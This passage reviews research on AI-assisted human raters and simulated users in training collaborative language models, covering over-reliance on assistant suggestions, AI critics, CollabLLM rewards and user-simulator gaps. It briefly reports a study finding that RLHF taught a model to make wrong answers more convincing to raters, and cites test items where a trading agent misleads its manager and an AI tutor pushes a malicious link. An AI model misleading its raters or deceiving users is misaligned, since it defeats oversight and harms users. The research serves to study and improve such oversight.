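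Among participants who had answered a survey about AI and automation a week earlier, the more skeptical ones were more accurate. They missed fewer wrong suggestions but also rejected more correct ones. This improved their accuracy because more than half of the scored suggestions were wrong, and it might not do so with an assistant that is usually right. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference. Whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong didn't matter either, although three mistakes in a row should reduce people's trust in an adviser if they notice them.

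The researchers also required half of the participants to enter the correct value whenever they rejected a suggestion. The effect of this extra work depends on which part of the paper you read:

- The abstract emphasizes that it made people less engaged and more likely to accept wrong suggestions.
- The simple comparison between groups shows more missed errors, but also fewer rejections of correct suggestions. Overall accuracy was slightly higher with the requirement, at 68% against 66%.
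- In the regressions, which also account for people's characteristics and the time they took, participants made fewer corrections and rejected fewer correct suggestions, while accuracy was unchanged.

The extra work probably made people less willing to reject suggestions, whether right or wrong, but no worse at telling the two apart. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites only the reluctance to correct wrong suggestions. This reluctance also matters most for training a successor, because accepting a wrong suggestion passes on the assistant's own mistakes, while rejecting a correct one is an error that does not.

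### When suggestions improve the labels

Fort and Sagot (2010), in *Influence of Pre-annotation on POS-tagged Corpus Development*, had known answers and an unassisted comparison, but only two annotators. Both annotators first labeled the part of speech of each word in 50 sentences from scratch. Later they corrected machine labels for the same sentences, half from a program with 96.4% accuracy and half from one with 81.6%.

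| | From scratch | Correcting the better program | From scratch | Correcting the worse program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate annotator | 98.4% | 98.2% | 98.1% | 95.8% |
| Less accurate annotator | 94.1% | 97.1% | 94.6% | 95.2% |

The less accurate annotator improved with either program, while the more accurate one gained nothing from the better program and lost over two points with the worse one. Fort and Sagot thought the errors behind that loss were so obvious that only a lapse in concentration could explain them. Both annotators said they had concentrated more when working from scratch. If so, the machine labels lowered accuracy by making the job feel easy rather than by persuading the annotator.

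The kind of error also changed. The more accurate annotator made mostly scattered mistakes when working from scratch, but when starting from the better program's labels, she or he repeated one of that program's recurring errors, labeling past participles as adjectives. This affected only a few words, but a reward model learns consistent mistakes rather than scattered ones.

Annotation projects still have good reasons to use pre-annotation. Fort and Sagot cite the Penn Treebank, a large collection of grammatically labeled English from the early 1990s. Its developers found that labeling from scratch took twice as long as correcting a program's output, produced twice as much disagreement between annotators, and had an error rate about 50% higher. Berzak and colleagues found human-based labels better, but in their study a second person had corrected the first person's work. One person correcting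 a program may well do better than one person working alone but worse than two people.

Suggestions are especially useful for finding what people overlook. In *WhoSaidIt*, annotators searched more than 10,000 items for clues to a speaker's characteristics. On a subset chosen for disagreement, their labels were nearly always right, but for most characteristics they had missed a large share of the cases, often around half. A language model caught some of these, including an Italian speaker's complaint that a dish didn't look vegetarian.

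Suggestions also don't always make labels more uniform. In *Evaluating the Impact of LLM-Assisted Annotation in a Perspectivized Setting*, Belcavello, Matos and colleagues (2025) asked five annotators to mark the background situations, such as buying or selling, that words in Brazilian news reports evoke. The annotators used a wider range of categories when they revised a model's labels than when they labeled from scratch, though they worked on different sentences in the two phases.

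In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo, 2025), 18 people marked normal and abnormal events in surveillance-style video. AI suggestions cut the average time by 23% and made annotators more consistent with one another, but the variety of labels they gave to events hardly changed. The paper concludes that the suggestions mainly helped people agree on when an event began and ended. It leaves open whether subtler anchoring occurred, because the study had no independent reference for what each video showed.

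Researchers often decide whether to show annotators a model's labels based on how much time it saves. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators checked a model's emotion labels for 40 passages of text, and agreed with the model and with each other 70–80% of the time. When they labeled without seeing the model's answers, agreement fell only slightly but the work took about 50% longer. The researchers therefore went back to showing the model's labels for the next 160 passages, so they had no unassisted judgments to check the model against on those passages.

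## Do assisted raters catch the assistant's own errors?

Annotation studies show that people move toward a model's suggestions, but many of those studies had no independent record of the right answers. Several studies of AI-assisted raters had one, so they can measure how much accuracy raters gain when the AI is right and how much they lose when it is wrong.

A rater can catch an assistant's false alarm by checking a single claim, but omissions are harder to notice.

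### The early case for AI critics

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) describes the research behind OpenAI's announcement that AI-written critiques help people notice flaws. The researchers trained models to summarize one aspect of a text and to criticize such summaries. In one example, a summary places a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique points out that the setting is a video game. People found about 50% more flaws in summaries when they could see the model's critiques. Some summaries were deliberately misleading, and assisted people found the intended flaw in these 50% more often.

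For every 10 flaws that unassisted people found, assisted people reported about 15, of which roughly 10 came directly from the model and 5 were their own. The drop from 10 to 5 doesn't prove that people looked less hard, because the model may have mentioned some flaws before they got to them. But even with a higher total, assisted people may have missed some flaws that the model overlooked and that they would have found without it.

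McAleese and colleagues extended the idea to computer code with a critic called CriticGPT. The researchers asked the contractors who inserted bugs for the test to check that an AI critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. Even so, CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did. For naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time, without knowing who had written each critique.

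The researchers then gave human reviewers the critic's comments as a starting point. The reviewers often kept or deleted comments, but less often added their own. Their finished critiques were more comprehensive than those of people working alone, but no more comprehensive than the critic's. They also contained fewer invented problems and nitpicks than the critic's. The reviewers in this experiment caught the critic's false alarms, but there is little sign that they caught the problems it had missed.

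This division of labor could still be useful for training. A longer list of objections tends to include more real bugs and more imaginary ones, so it becomes more practical when a person deletes the imaginary ones. McAleese and colleagues didn't know which balance of real and imaginary bugs would produce the best training data.

### Unassisted raters can be misled too

The early worry that models might learn to produce work that only looks good also applies to raters without an assistant, so their judgment is not a clean baseline. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues found that training on human feedback made a model's wrong answers more convincing to raters. Working without an assistant therefore doesn't necessarily make a rater independent of the model under review, which may have learned from earlier ratings what people tend to accept.

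Another difficulty is that people who work online can consult an AI on their own. Xu and colleagues allowed their "unassisted" participants to use the internet and AI tools, as long as they didn't rely only on AI. Shi and colleagues prohibited outside help on one of their eight tasks and don't know how much people used the internet on the others.

### How much of the AI's work should a rater see?

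Jain and colleagues had people judge whether single sentences from Gemini's answers to real users were accurate. Three specially trained fact-checkers had already decided the correct label for each of the 1,918 sentences by majority vote. The AI assistant, a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained for this task, split the sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and took its confidence to be the share of valid runs that gave the most common verdict.

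The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences, and majority votes of unassisted raters were right on 80.6%. On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the raters did better, with 71.3% right to the AI's 60.5%. The researchers concentrated on these sentences because human judgment had the most to add there.

The experiment had ten conditions, with about 72 people in each. One group worked without help. The other nine saw different selections of the AI's work, such as only the search results, only the verdict, or everything including the confidence score. One of these nine groups saw an argument that the sentence was accurate and an argument that it wasn't. The interface warned assisted raters in several places that the information could mislead them.

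Showing raters the search results and selected quotations, without the AI's reasoning or verdict, was the only kind of help that clearly raised average accuracy on the 280 sentences. It raised individual raters' accuracy from 67.3% to 73.3%. When the AI's hidden verdict was right, accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the verdict was wrong, accuracy was 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without it, a difference that could easily be chance.

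Adding the reasoning and the verdict increased the gains but also introduced losses. These raters reached 84–86% accuracy where the AI was right, but their odds of answering correctly fell by about half where it was wrong. This is over-reliance, which means accepting wrong AI output that one would have judged correctly alone. For the version without a confidence score, the published figures imply that accuracy on the AI's mistakes fell from 61.5% to roughly 45%. Such a drop can reverse a reward because raters go from usually right to usually wrong about the AI's mistakes.

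The opposing arguments had no detectable effect. Jain and colleagues suggest that people may have ignored them because the arguments were twice as long as any other form of help.

The evidence for over-reliance here is stronger than the evidence that showing quotations alone helps. The overall gain from quotations (p = 0.023) was the only significant result among nine comparisons with the unassisted group. If none of the nine kinds of help had any effect and the comparisons were independent, at least one result that strong would still turn up about one time in five. The evidence is somewhat stronger for the gain on sentences that the AI got right (p = 0.009) and much stronger for the harm from showing reasoning and verdicts together (p < 0.001).

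Paying raters for accuracy didn't solve the problem. In a further experiment, raters who were at least 80% accurate received a bonus equal to their hourly pay. Unassisted raters' accuracy on the sentences that the AI got wrong rose from 61.4% to 67.1%. But with the same bonus, raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict had only about a third the odds of judging those sentences correctly that unassisted raters had. Beck and colleagues' bonus made no clear difference either.

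### Combining the AI's answers with the raters'

Jain and colleagues also tried keeping the AI's verdict wherever its confidence was above 62% and having raters decide the remaining 280 sentences. This combination was right on 89.3% of all sentences when the raters were unassisted, and on 91.3% when they saw the search results and quotations. The AI alone was right on 87.7%, so dividing the work this way achieved complementarity on a realistic task.

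The size of the gain is less certain. The researchers chose the 62% cutoff using the same sentences on which they reported the results, which tends to overstate how well a method works. They also collected the evidence-assisted ratings later, from a pool that included people who had taken part before. Some of the improvement from 89.3% to 91.3% may therefore come from practice.

Practice changed the results considerably. In a later wave with the same pool, unassisted individuals were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1%. Combining their majority votes with the AI's verdicts gave 90.3% accuracy. Search results and quotations no longer made a detectable difference on the low-confidence sentences, and the fullest display, which included the verdict and the confidence score, now reduced overall accuracy.

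This is consistent with skilled raters having less to learn from the assistant and more correct judgments that it could lead them to change. It also means that an assistant that is harmless when raters are new to a task may not stay harmless as they gain skill.

### Harder questions and more kinds of task

Xu and colleagues asked whether such results extend beyond fact-checking. They drew questions from nine sources, covering expert knowledge, long texts, fact lookup and the detection of deceptive AI behavior. They gave people help on the questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident. The final test used 122 of these questions, and the model had answered 46 of them correctly.

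In one condition, raters saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a brief explanation. Individual raters' accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's own 37.7%. Most of the gain came from questions the model got right, where raters' accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9%. On the 76 questions the model got wrong, it went from 19.3% to 24.6%, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from no change.

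When the model was wrong, people still adopted its suggestion 61% of the time. Those who did were right in 22.0% of cases, and those who rejected the suggestion were right in 28.9%. The researchers interpret this as over-reliance. It is weaker evidence than Jain and colleagues found, because people who reject a suggestion may know more about the question, and because average accuracy on these items didn't fall below the unassisted level. The experiment does show that people became much better at recognizing the model's correct answers, but not clearly better at recognizing its mistakes.

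In the other condition, the subtask method described earlier, the model also wrote the final answer. On the 17 test questions about deceptive behavior, every final answer was wrong, whereas unassisted majorities had been right on 9. In one of the conversations, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link. The model wrote ten subtasks about gardening, the tutor's supposed subject, and none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

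### Accuracy holds steady while corrections disappear

Shi and colleagues ran the largest of these studies, collecting 35,613 judgments from 416 people. Among other tasks, raters decided whether a household robot should refuse an instruction and whether an AI's message was deceptive.

The researchers adapted both kinds of help from work by Xu and colleagues. In one, Claude Sonnet supplied up to three candidate answers with reasons, shown in random order and without the model's confidence so that none was marked as the favorite. In the other, Gemini divided the question into subtasks, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the rater.

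Committees of three raters were right on 62.5% of items without assistance, 61.7% with candidate answers, and 64.5% with subtasks. On these figures alone, neither kind of help made much difference.

The effect of assistance depended on whether the model providing it got the item right. On items the model got wrong, committee accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% with Sonnet's candidate answers and from 36.2% to 21.8% with Gemini's subtasks. On items the model got right, accuracy rose by 7.3 and 11.5 percentage points, respectively.

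The two changes nearly cancel out. Sonnet was wrong on 34.7% of items, so the 16.1-point fall on those items lowers the committees' overall accuracy by about 5.6 points. The 7.3-point rise on the other 65.3% raises it by about 4.8, leaving a net loss of 0.8 points. But the share of all items on which a committee could correct Sonnet fell from 12.7% to about 7.1%.

Assisted committees therefore made about 44% fewer corrections to Sonnet's answers and about 40% fewer to Gemini's. By the earlier formula, a 44% loss is about enough to reverse the reward even for raters who would have been right 90% of the time without assistance, although most of these tasks were not choices between two outputs.

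### How raters lost correct answers

Some items show how this happened. In one, a trading agent bought shares after repeated insider tips, then told its manager that it had not acted directly on the tips but had considered them in its decision. According to the reference answer, the message was not deceptive, because it disclosed the tips' role. All three unassisted raters agreed. The three raters who saw Sonnet's candidates were shown both answers, each with a reason, and all chose "deceptive." They were also less confident than the unassisted raters, so they seem to have had doubts but followed the suggestion anyway.

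The right answer was often among the other candidates, but raters seldom picked it. On the deception task, when Sonnet's preferred candidate was wrong and another was right, only 11% of the raters who picked a listed answer picked the right one. On Attune, a task about which of two replies a user had preferred, the figure was 16%. Raters couldn't see which candidate Sonnet preferred, so they were probably swayed by the answers and reasons themselves. Some wrong answers may also appeal to both people and models.

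Subtasks could also steer people. For one pair of nearly identical replies, Gemini answered several smaller questions about which reply was better, and its answers favored the same one. All three assisted raters chose that reply, while all three unassisted raters chose the other. Gemini's answers were less independent than they looked because they all came from one model. On CulturalBench, a test of cultural knowledge, Gemini filled in 96% of the subtasks, so people mostly reviewed its work.

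Some of the raters' wrong answers were not copies of the model's mistake. For one question, raters had to name a Danish film director from clues about other people's birth years. Gemini's final answer was right, but its subtasks contained different intermediate facts for each of the three raters, who arrived at three different wrong directors. Scattered errors like these matter less for training than consistent ones.

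### How much weight can these figures bear?

Shi and colleagues describe their comparisons as observational, so the changes don't estimate the effect of assistance. They ran the conditions as separate studies, and their records don't establish that participants were randomly assigned, so the groups may have differed in ability or effort. However, the assisted groups did better on items the model got right and worse on items it got wrong. A difference in ability or effort alone would be an odd explanation for this pattern, since a weaker group should do worse on both kinds of item.

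A more awkward problem is that the researchers classified items by the answers Sonnet and Gemini gave when tested alone, while the advice people saw came from separate runs. On fact lookup and cultural knowledge, the models could search the web when tested alone but not when acting as assistants. Some "model-right" items may therefore have come with bad advice, and some "model-wrong" items with good advice.

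The missing search tool probably explains much of a 26-point drop in accuracy on fact lookup with Sonnet's candidates. But its effect on that task can't explain most of the lost corrections. Unassisted committees corrected Sonnet on only about 30 of the 300 fact-lookup questions, while the loss across all tasks was about 220 corrections. The cultural questions could account for more of the loss, since there were 1,227 of them.

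The robot task is useful here because it doesn't depend on web search. Committees rejected 89.7% of detailed unsafe plans without assistance, 81.2% with Sonnet's candidates, and 84.9% with Gemini's subtasks. Both kinds of assistance made them better at accepting safe plans. When unassisted people corrected Sonnet on detailed plans, Sonnet had nearly always accepted an unsafe one, a mistake that committees made more often with assistance.

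One method always used Sonnet and the other always used Gemini, so a difference between the methods could come from either the method or the model. Some of the reference answers are also debatable. On Attune, for instance, the answer counted as right was the one the original user had preferred, but raters couldn't see the earlier conversation.

The researchers also report finding and fixing two mistakes. On one task, leftover ratings had enlarged the unassisted committees to about seven members, while the assisted committees had about three. Larger committees vote more accurately, so this had reversed the apparent effect of assistance. On the cultural questions, software had discarded about a quarter of the unassisted responses because of their formatting, but almost none from the subtask condition. Errors like these, if unnoticed, could make an assistant look better or worse than it is.

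### Why one study found no fall

The table compares the three studies. The figures from Jain and colleagues and Xu and colleagues are for individual raters, except in Xu and colleagues' subtask condition, where the model wrote the final answer. The figures from Shi and colleagues are for committees of three. Figures marked "about" are calculated from published results.

| Study and kind of help | Accuracy where the AI was right | Accuracy where the AI was wrong |
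|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues: search results and quotations | 71.3% → 79.3% | 61.5% → 64.0% |
| Jain and colleagues: the same, plus reasoning and verdict | 71.3% → 86% | 61.5% → about 45% |
| Xu and colleagues: two candidate answers | 43.5% → 60.9% | 19.3% → 24.6% |
| Xu and colleagues: subtasks | 43.5% → 35.8% | 19.3% → 20.5% |
| Shi and colleagues: up to three candidate answers | about 76% → 84% | 36.7% → 20.6% |
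| Shi and colleagues: subtasks | about 78% → 89% | 36.2% → 21.8% |

On items the model got wrong, candidate answers reduced accuracy in the study by Shi and colleagues but slightly raised it in the study by Xu and colleagues. This is partly because accuracy in the second study had little room to fall. Participants there were right on only 19.3% of these items without help, which is close to the level that Shi and colleagues' committees fell to with help.

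The advice may also have been better because GPT-5-mini could use web search and run code when it prepared its two candidate answers, so one could be right even on a question the model usually got wrong. This must have happened at times, since some people who adopted a suggestion on those questions answered correctly. The unassisted group's access to AI tools may have further narrowed the difference between the groups.

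The 95% interval for the change on items the model got wrong runs from a fall of 2.2 points to a rise of 12.7. This excludes a fall as large as the one Shi and colleagues found, but the interval is probably too narrow. It is about as wide as 228 independent ratings would give. The ratings were not fully independent, because 46 people gave all the assisted answers and each question received three of them.

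The result also depends on whether we look at individuals or groups. In the published majority votes, unassisted groups corrected 19 of GPT-5-mini's 76 errors and assisted groups corrected 17, but a difference of two questions is far too small to mean anything. Overall, Xu and colleagues provide little evidence against the possibility that assistance reduces corrections in settings where unassisted people would make more of them.

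### Comparison with other human-AI teams

Human-AI teams often fail to match what one of the partners could do alone, according to Jain and colleagues' summary of *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone. Teams are more likely to succeed when people are better than the AI at the task, or when the AI does only part of the work.

The best result from Jain and colleagues meets both conditions. People were more accurate than the AI on the sentences they received, and the AI gathered evidence but left the verdict to them. The committees tested by Shi and colleagues also seemed well placed to benefit, since they were about as accurate as the models and made different mistakes, but neither kind of help made use of this.

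Sending only selected items to people hasn't reliably solved the problem either. Xu and colleagues gained just 0.4 points over the AI alone this way. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and human-AI pairing, and even with the best routing rule for each, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the better single source. Routing by confidence works only if the AI tends to be less confident when it is wrong. This was true of Jain and colleagues' fact-checker, but on Xu and colleagues' deception tasks, GPT-5-mini's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones no better than chance.

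Even good routing can't correct an error if assistance leads the rater to accept it. In the insider-trading example, the model's confidence was low enough that a routing rule would have sent the item to a person, but an assisted rater would have confirmed the error that an unassisted rater would have fixed.

### What these studies leave out

None of the three studies trained a new model on the labels it collected. Jain, Xu, Shi and their colleagues measured whether assisted people were right, so the effect on a successor model is still an inference from how reward models learn.

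The tasks also differ from judging a collaborative model, because most had a fixed answer that an outsider could in principle work out. Attune comes closest, since it concerns which reply a user preferred during a conversation. On its test items, unassisted committees matched the user's choice only 46.1% of the time, no better than guessing between two replies. The rate was 50.2% with Sonnet's candidates and 44.7% with Gemini's subtasks. These raters did not have the earlier conversation, so they had little independent knowledge of what the user wanted that an assistant could preserve or destroy.

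## What happens when the people in the team are simulated?

Unlike the Attune raters, a simulated user takes part in the conversation, and a developer can give it a goal in advance. But replacing the person makes the training more circular. A human rater with an AI assistant can still notice something the assistant missed, whereas in fully simulated training any objection has to come from another language model.

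### How CollabLLM rewards a reply

CollabLLM, the training method developed by Wu and colleagues, works in four steps:

1. A model reads a conversation that ends with a user's message and writes a candidate reply.
2. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, playing the user, responds to that reply, and the two models continue for up to two more turns. Its instructions tell it to be vague at first, make occasional mistakes and stay focused on its goal. In writing tasks, they include the finished article that the user supposedly wants.
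3. A formula scores the resulting conversation. The researchers sample three continuations for each reply and average their scores.
4. Training makes replies with higher averages more likely.

In symbols, the reward for a reply *m* is

$$\text{MR}(m \mid h, g) = \mathbb{E}_{f}\left[R^*(h, m, f \mid g)\right]$$

Here *h* is the conversation so far, *g* is the user's goal, and *f* is a possible continuation. The reward is the expected score *R*\* of the whole conversation, where

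$$R^* \approx S - \min(\lambda \times \text{tokens},\ 1) + J$$

*S* measures task success by comparing the final result with a reference. Documents are scored on how much their wording overlaps with a published article, code on whether it passes tests, and math on whether the answer matches a known one. The middle term penalizes length in tokens, the words and word fragments that models process. In writing tasks λ is 0.0001, so a conversation of 2,500 tokens loses 0.25. In code and math tasks λ is five times higher, so the penalty reaches its maximum at 2,000 tokens and doesn't increase after that. *J* is a model judge's rating, from 0 to 1, of how engaging the exchange was.

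In one example, a programmer wants a function that splits a text file into words. The first reply gives code immediately, but the code also removes punctuation and common words, which the programmer never asked for. The second reply asks about such choices first. A model judge that rated single replies for helpfulness gave the code a higher rating. CollabLLM's reward was higher for the questions, because the answers led to a correct program within two turns.

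The same formula can discourage a good question. Suppose, with invented scores, that a reply that only polishes the bus essay scores 0.35 for the result and 0.50 from the judge, minus 0.20 for length, for a total of 0.65. Another reply asks about the lost fares, which adds 500 tokens and raises the length penalty to 0.25. If the reference essay discusses fares, the simulated writer can supply the missing paragraph. The result might then score 0.40 and the judge might give 0.60, for a total of 0.75. If the reference essay ignores fares, the simulated writer has nothing to add. If the judge also gives no credit for the question, only the length penalty changes, so the total is 0.60 and training discourages the question. Whether the model learns to ask therefore depends heavily on what the reference contains.

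### Results with simulated users and with people

Wu and colleagues trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B this way and compared it with the same model prompted to ask questions. In simulated conversations, the best-known version of the trained model improved task scores by an average of 18.5% and interactivity ratings by 46.3%, while using 13.3% fewer tokens. These gains are relative; the share of programs that passed their tests rose from 11.0% to 13.0%, and the share of correct math answers from 12.5% to 16.5%. The large gain in interactivity is less surprising because the training reward included a model judge's rating of much the same quality.

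The trained model also learned to ask when it didn't need to. On a separate test of reading questions, it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16% before training. But the share of clear questions it answered directly fell from 90% to 72%.

The researchers then recruited 201 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each wrote a blog post, a personal statement or a piece of creative writing over at least eight turns with one of three unnamed assistants: the original model, the prompted one or the trained one. People were 17.6% more satisfied with the trained model than with the original and spent 10.4% less time using it. About 57% of its users rated their document 9 or 10 out of 10, compared with 39% of the original model's users. Some praised it for raising things they hadn't thought of, but others complained that it asked for information they had already given.

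So training with a simulated user can benefit real users. But the writers graded their own documents, so an omission that neither they nor the model noticed would not have lowered the score.

### Conventions that strangers do not share

Cooperative games are the clearest small example of how training with an artificial partner can go wrong, because the rules determine the score without human judgment. In a 2020 paper, Hengyuan Hu and colleagues described a game in which two players each choose one of ten levers without communicating. They score only if they choose the same lever. Nine levers are worth 1 point each and the tenth is worth 0.9.

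Two copies of a program that practice together will tend to settle on one of the nine 1-point levers, say the fourth, and score 1 every time. A program that practiced separately might have settled on the seventh. If two separately trained programs have each picked one of the nine at random, they match one time in nine, for an average of 0.11 points. Sensible strangers would both choose the 0.9 lever, since it is the only one they can single out without prior agreement.

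Hu and colleagues' remedy, called other-play, trains a strategy π to solve

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\phi}\left[J(\pi, \phi(\pi))\right]$$

where φ randomly relabels the partner's game in a way that leaves the rules unchanged, and *J* is the joint score. "Always choose the fourth lever" now fails during practice, because the partner's fourth lever is a different one. In Hanabi, a card game in which players give each other hints, other-play produced better results than ordinary self-play when agents met partners trained separately. A preliminary test with people pointed the same way.

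Conversation has no obvious set of harmless relabelings, so this remedy doesn't transfer easily. Micah Carroll and colleagues had tried another remedy in 2019, using a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen and deliver soups. Agents trained with copies of themselves did well together but much worse with people. The researchers then trained a model to imitate recorded human players, and an agent that practiced with this model coordinated better with real people.

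*CollabBench* (2026) extends such games to language models, using simulated teammates with different personalities, such as an anxious one who sends many messages. With these teammates, scores in a cooking game fell by 23.1%, and a household task took 9.3% more steps. Training with the varied teammates improved game performance by 19.5% over the base model. But language models generated the teammates' behavior, and the benchmark also measures success with simulated teammates. An agent could learn to work with many kinds of simulated teammates and still be unprepared to work with people.

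### The same experiment in conversation

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) ran a version of Carroll's experiment with chat assistants. They trained copies of one small model, Qwen2.5-3B, with different simulated users and kept everything else the same, including the learning algorithm and the two model judges that scored each conversation.

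All four simulated users in the main comparison started from the same larger Qwen model. The simplest was a role-player that received a goal and a prompt adapted from CollabLLM. The second role-player began with a real person's first message and made up the rest. The third also received a random personality, such as that of an impatient person or a careless typist. The fourth also began with a real first message, but the researchers first fine-tuned its model on real users' messages from about 269,000 conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chats with OpenAI's models.

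The table shows the assistants' results, with judge scores out of 100. WildBench is a set of 1,024 difficult requests from real users. Three other model judges checked the replies to these against a list of requirements. Suh and colleagues changed judges because an assistant can learn to exploit a particular judge's biases, which may include favoring models similar to itself. The win rates are against the untrained assistant, with ties counted as half a win.

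| Training partner | Judge score with the simplest role-player | Judge score with the fitted simulator | Win rate on WildBench | Win rate with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.5 | 60.9 | – | – |
| Simplest role-player | 88.5 | 72.9 | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Role-player with real first message | 87.6 | 78.2 | 59.9% | not tested |
| The same, with personalities | 87.6 | 80.3 | 61.3% | not tested |
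| Fitted simulator | 88.7 | 82.5 | 68.4% | 58.1% |

For the last column, 283 people did writing tasks with two unnamed assistants side by side. They chose the better reply at each turn, for at least five turns, and the conversation continued from that reply. The assistant trained with the simplest role-player won 51% of comparisons with the untrained one (95% interval 46.5–54.9%). The assistant trained with the fitted simulator won 58% of comparisons with the untrained one (54.3–61.8%) and 57% with the one trained with the role-player.

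A developer who tested the assistant trained with the role-player only with that same partner would have seen a 20-point gain, but people had no preference between it and the untrained assistant. The training seems to have been wasted rather than harmful. The testing was misleading because all four trained assistants scored about the same with the simplest role-player.

The test with people changed two things at once, because the fitted simulator had both real first messages and learned follow-ups. On WildBench, real first messages raised the win rate from 55.4% to 59.9%, and learned follow-ups raised it to 68.4%. Both probably help, the follow-ups more than the first messages.

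Using a larger role-player did not clearly help. Role-players built on newer Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion parameters gave win rates of 60.0% and 63.3% on WildBench, compared with the earlier 61.3%. By contrast, enlarging the fitted simulator from 14 to 32 billion parameters raised the win rate from 68.4% to 75.0%. Suh and colleagues suspect that a stronger role-player writes more fluent messages without writing more like a person. The role-players also almost never ended a conversation, while the fitted simulator usually stopped when real users did.

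The choice of simulator mattered most for creative writing, role-playing and editing, and made no clear difference for math or coding. Math and coding tasks usually have a correct answer, so success there probably depends less on how the user behaves.

A simulated user may also be unnecessary. In another run, the assistant wrote only the next reply in real WildChat conversations, and the judges scored that reply. This assistant tied with the fitted simulator's assistant on WildBench and beat all three of the main role-players' assistants. WildBench favors this method because it also tests a single reply to an existing conversation. In longer simulated conversations, the fitted simulator's assistant was ahead by about one or two points out of 100.

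### Where the real messages came from

Fitting a simulator to real messages brings human behavior into training, but the people who wrote those messages were already talking to chatbots. The WildChat messages used for training date from April 2023 to May 2024, and were written to GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. The writers may have learned what to ask those models for and which faults weren't worth mentioning. If they rarely asked for counterarguments, the simulator will rarely generate such requests.

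Suh and colleagues checked whether the results depended on those chatbots by fitting a second simulator to later conversations, mostly with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 mini. With this second simulator, the assistant trained with the first fitted simulator scored 82.8, and the best of the role-players' assistants scored 76.8. This is good evidence that the advantage extends to users of newer chatbots. It is weaker evidence about people who have never adapted to a chatbot, since users of the later models had also been chatting with OpenAI products.

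### Why did CollabLLM's gains reach people?

CollabLLM also used a role-player as its simulated user, with a prompt very similar to the one that failed in the later study. Suh and colleagues don't explain why the outcomes differed, but the two projects also differed in other ways.

CollabLLM's task score depended on published articles, program tests and known math answers, so pleasing the simulated user was not enough. In the later study, model judges supplied the entire reward. This difference matters in principle, but it probably isn't the main explanation for the writing results. In simulated writing tasks, the trained model's similarity score rose only from 35.0 to 36.8, or 38.5 in the best version. People mostly praised its questions and guidance.

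Two other differences seem more likely to have mattered. First, CollabLLM directly rewarded engagement and brevity, while the judges in the later study scored general helpfulness. Second, GPT-4o, a much stronger model than the one being trained, wrote the assistant's side of CollabLLM's initial training conversations, whereas the assistants in the later study learned only from their own attempts. CollabLLM's model may have learned good habits from GPT-4o that would have pleased people no matter who played the user in training.

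The tests also differed. CollabLLM's participants rated a whole conversation with one assistant, so their ratings could reflect the benefit of a question that only helped several turns later. In the other test, participants chose between two replies at every turn, which may favor the reply that delivers a draft immediately. One participant preferred the role-player's assistant simply because it wrote a longer letter. But this format still showed the benefit of the fitted simulator, so it can't have hidden every improvement.

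Wu and colleagues also told participants to reveal their ideas gradually and answer the assistant's questions, which made them behave somewhat like the simulated user. This may have made the gains easier to reproduce than with someone in a hurry. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to keep CollabLLM's reward and initial training data and change only the simulated user.

### Simulated users cooperate more and object less

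*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people. Both played customers dealing with the same AI agent in 165 airline and retail tasks, such as booking a flight. The best simulator scored 76.0 on a 100-point index of resemblance to human users. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

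GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its turns, compared with 15% for people. Only 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. People complained or blamed the agent more often, while many simulators tried another approach without complaining. The researchers detected such reactions by matching words and phrases, so the counts are approximate and include turns in which the agent had done nothing wrong. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people, but more with most of the general-purpose simulators, and 77.8% with the easiest one.

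Zhou and colleagues also had models rate the conversations. GPT-5.1 gave the agent higher ratings than people did for being humanlike and for willingness to use it again, but it was slightly stricter about whether the task had succeeded. It was therefore more lenient about the experience of working with the agent, which judges are often used to assess when training collaborative models.

When a model trains with simulated users, a user's objection is one of the few signs that the model has made a mistake. If the simulated user adapts to the mistake instead of objecting, the conversation may still end well, and training then rewards the mistake along with the rest of the model's behavior.

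*UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) tested seven simulated users with one agent on 375 tasks and checked whether each simulator followed its instructions. The most common failure was volunteering information before the agent asked for it, as when one simulator gave its name and phone number in its opening message. This hardly affected the agent's success rate, but in successful conversations the agent asked 0.26 fewer questions and made 1.06 fewer tool calls, the steps in which it looks something up or takes an action. A model trained on such conversations could earn full reward without learning to ask, though Jain and Sandhu did not test this by training one.

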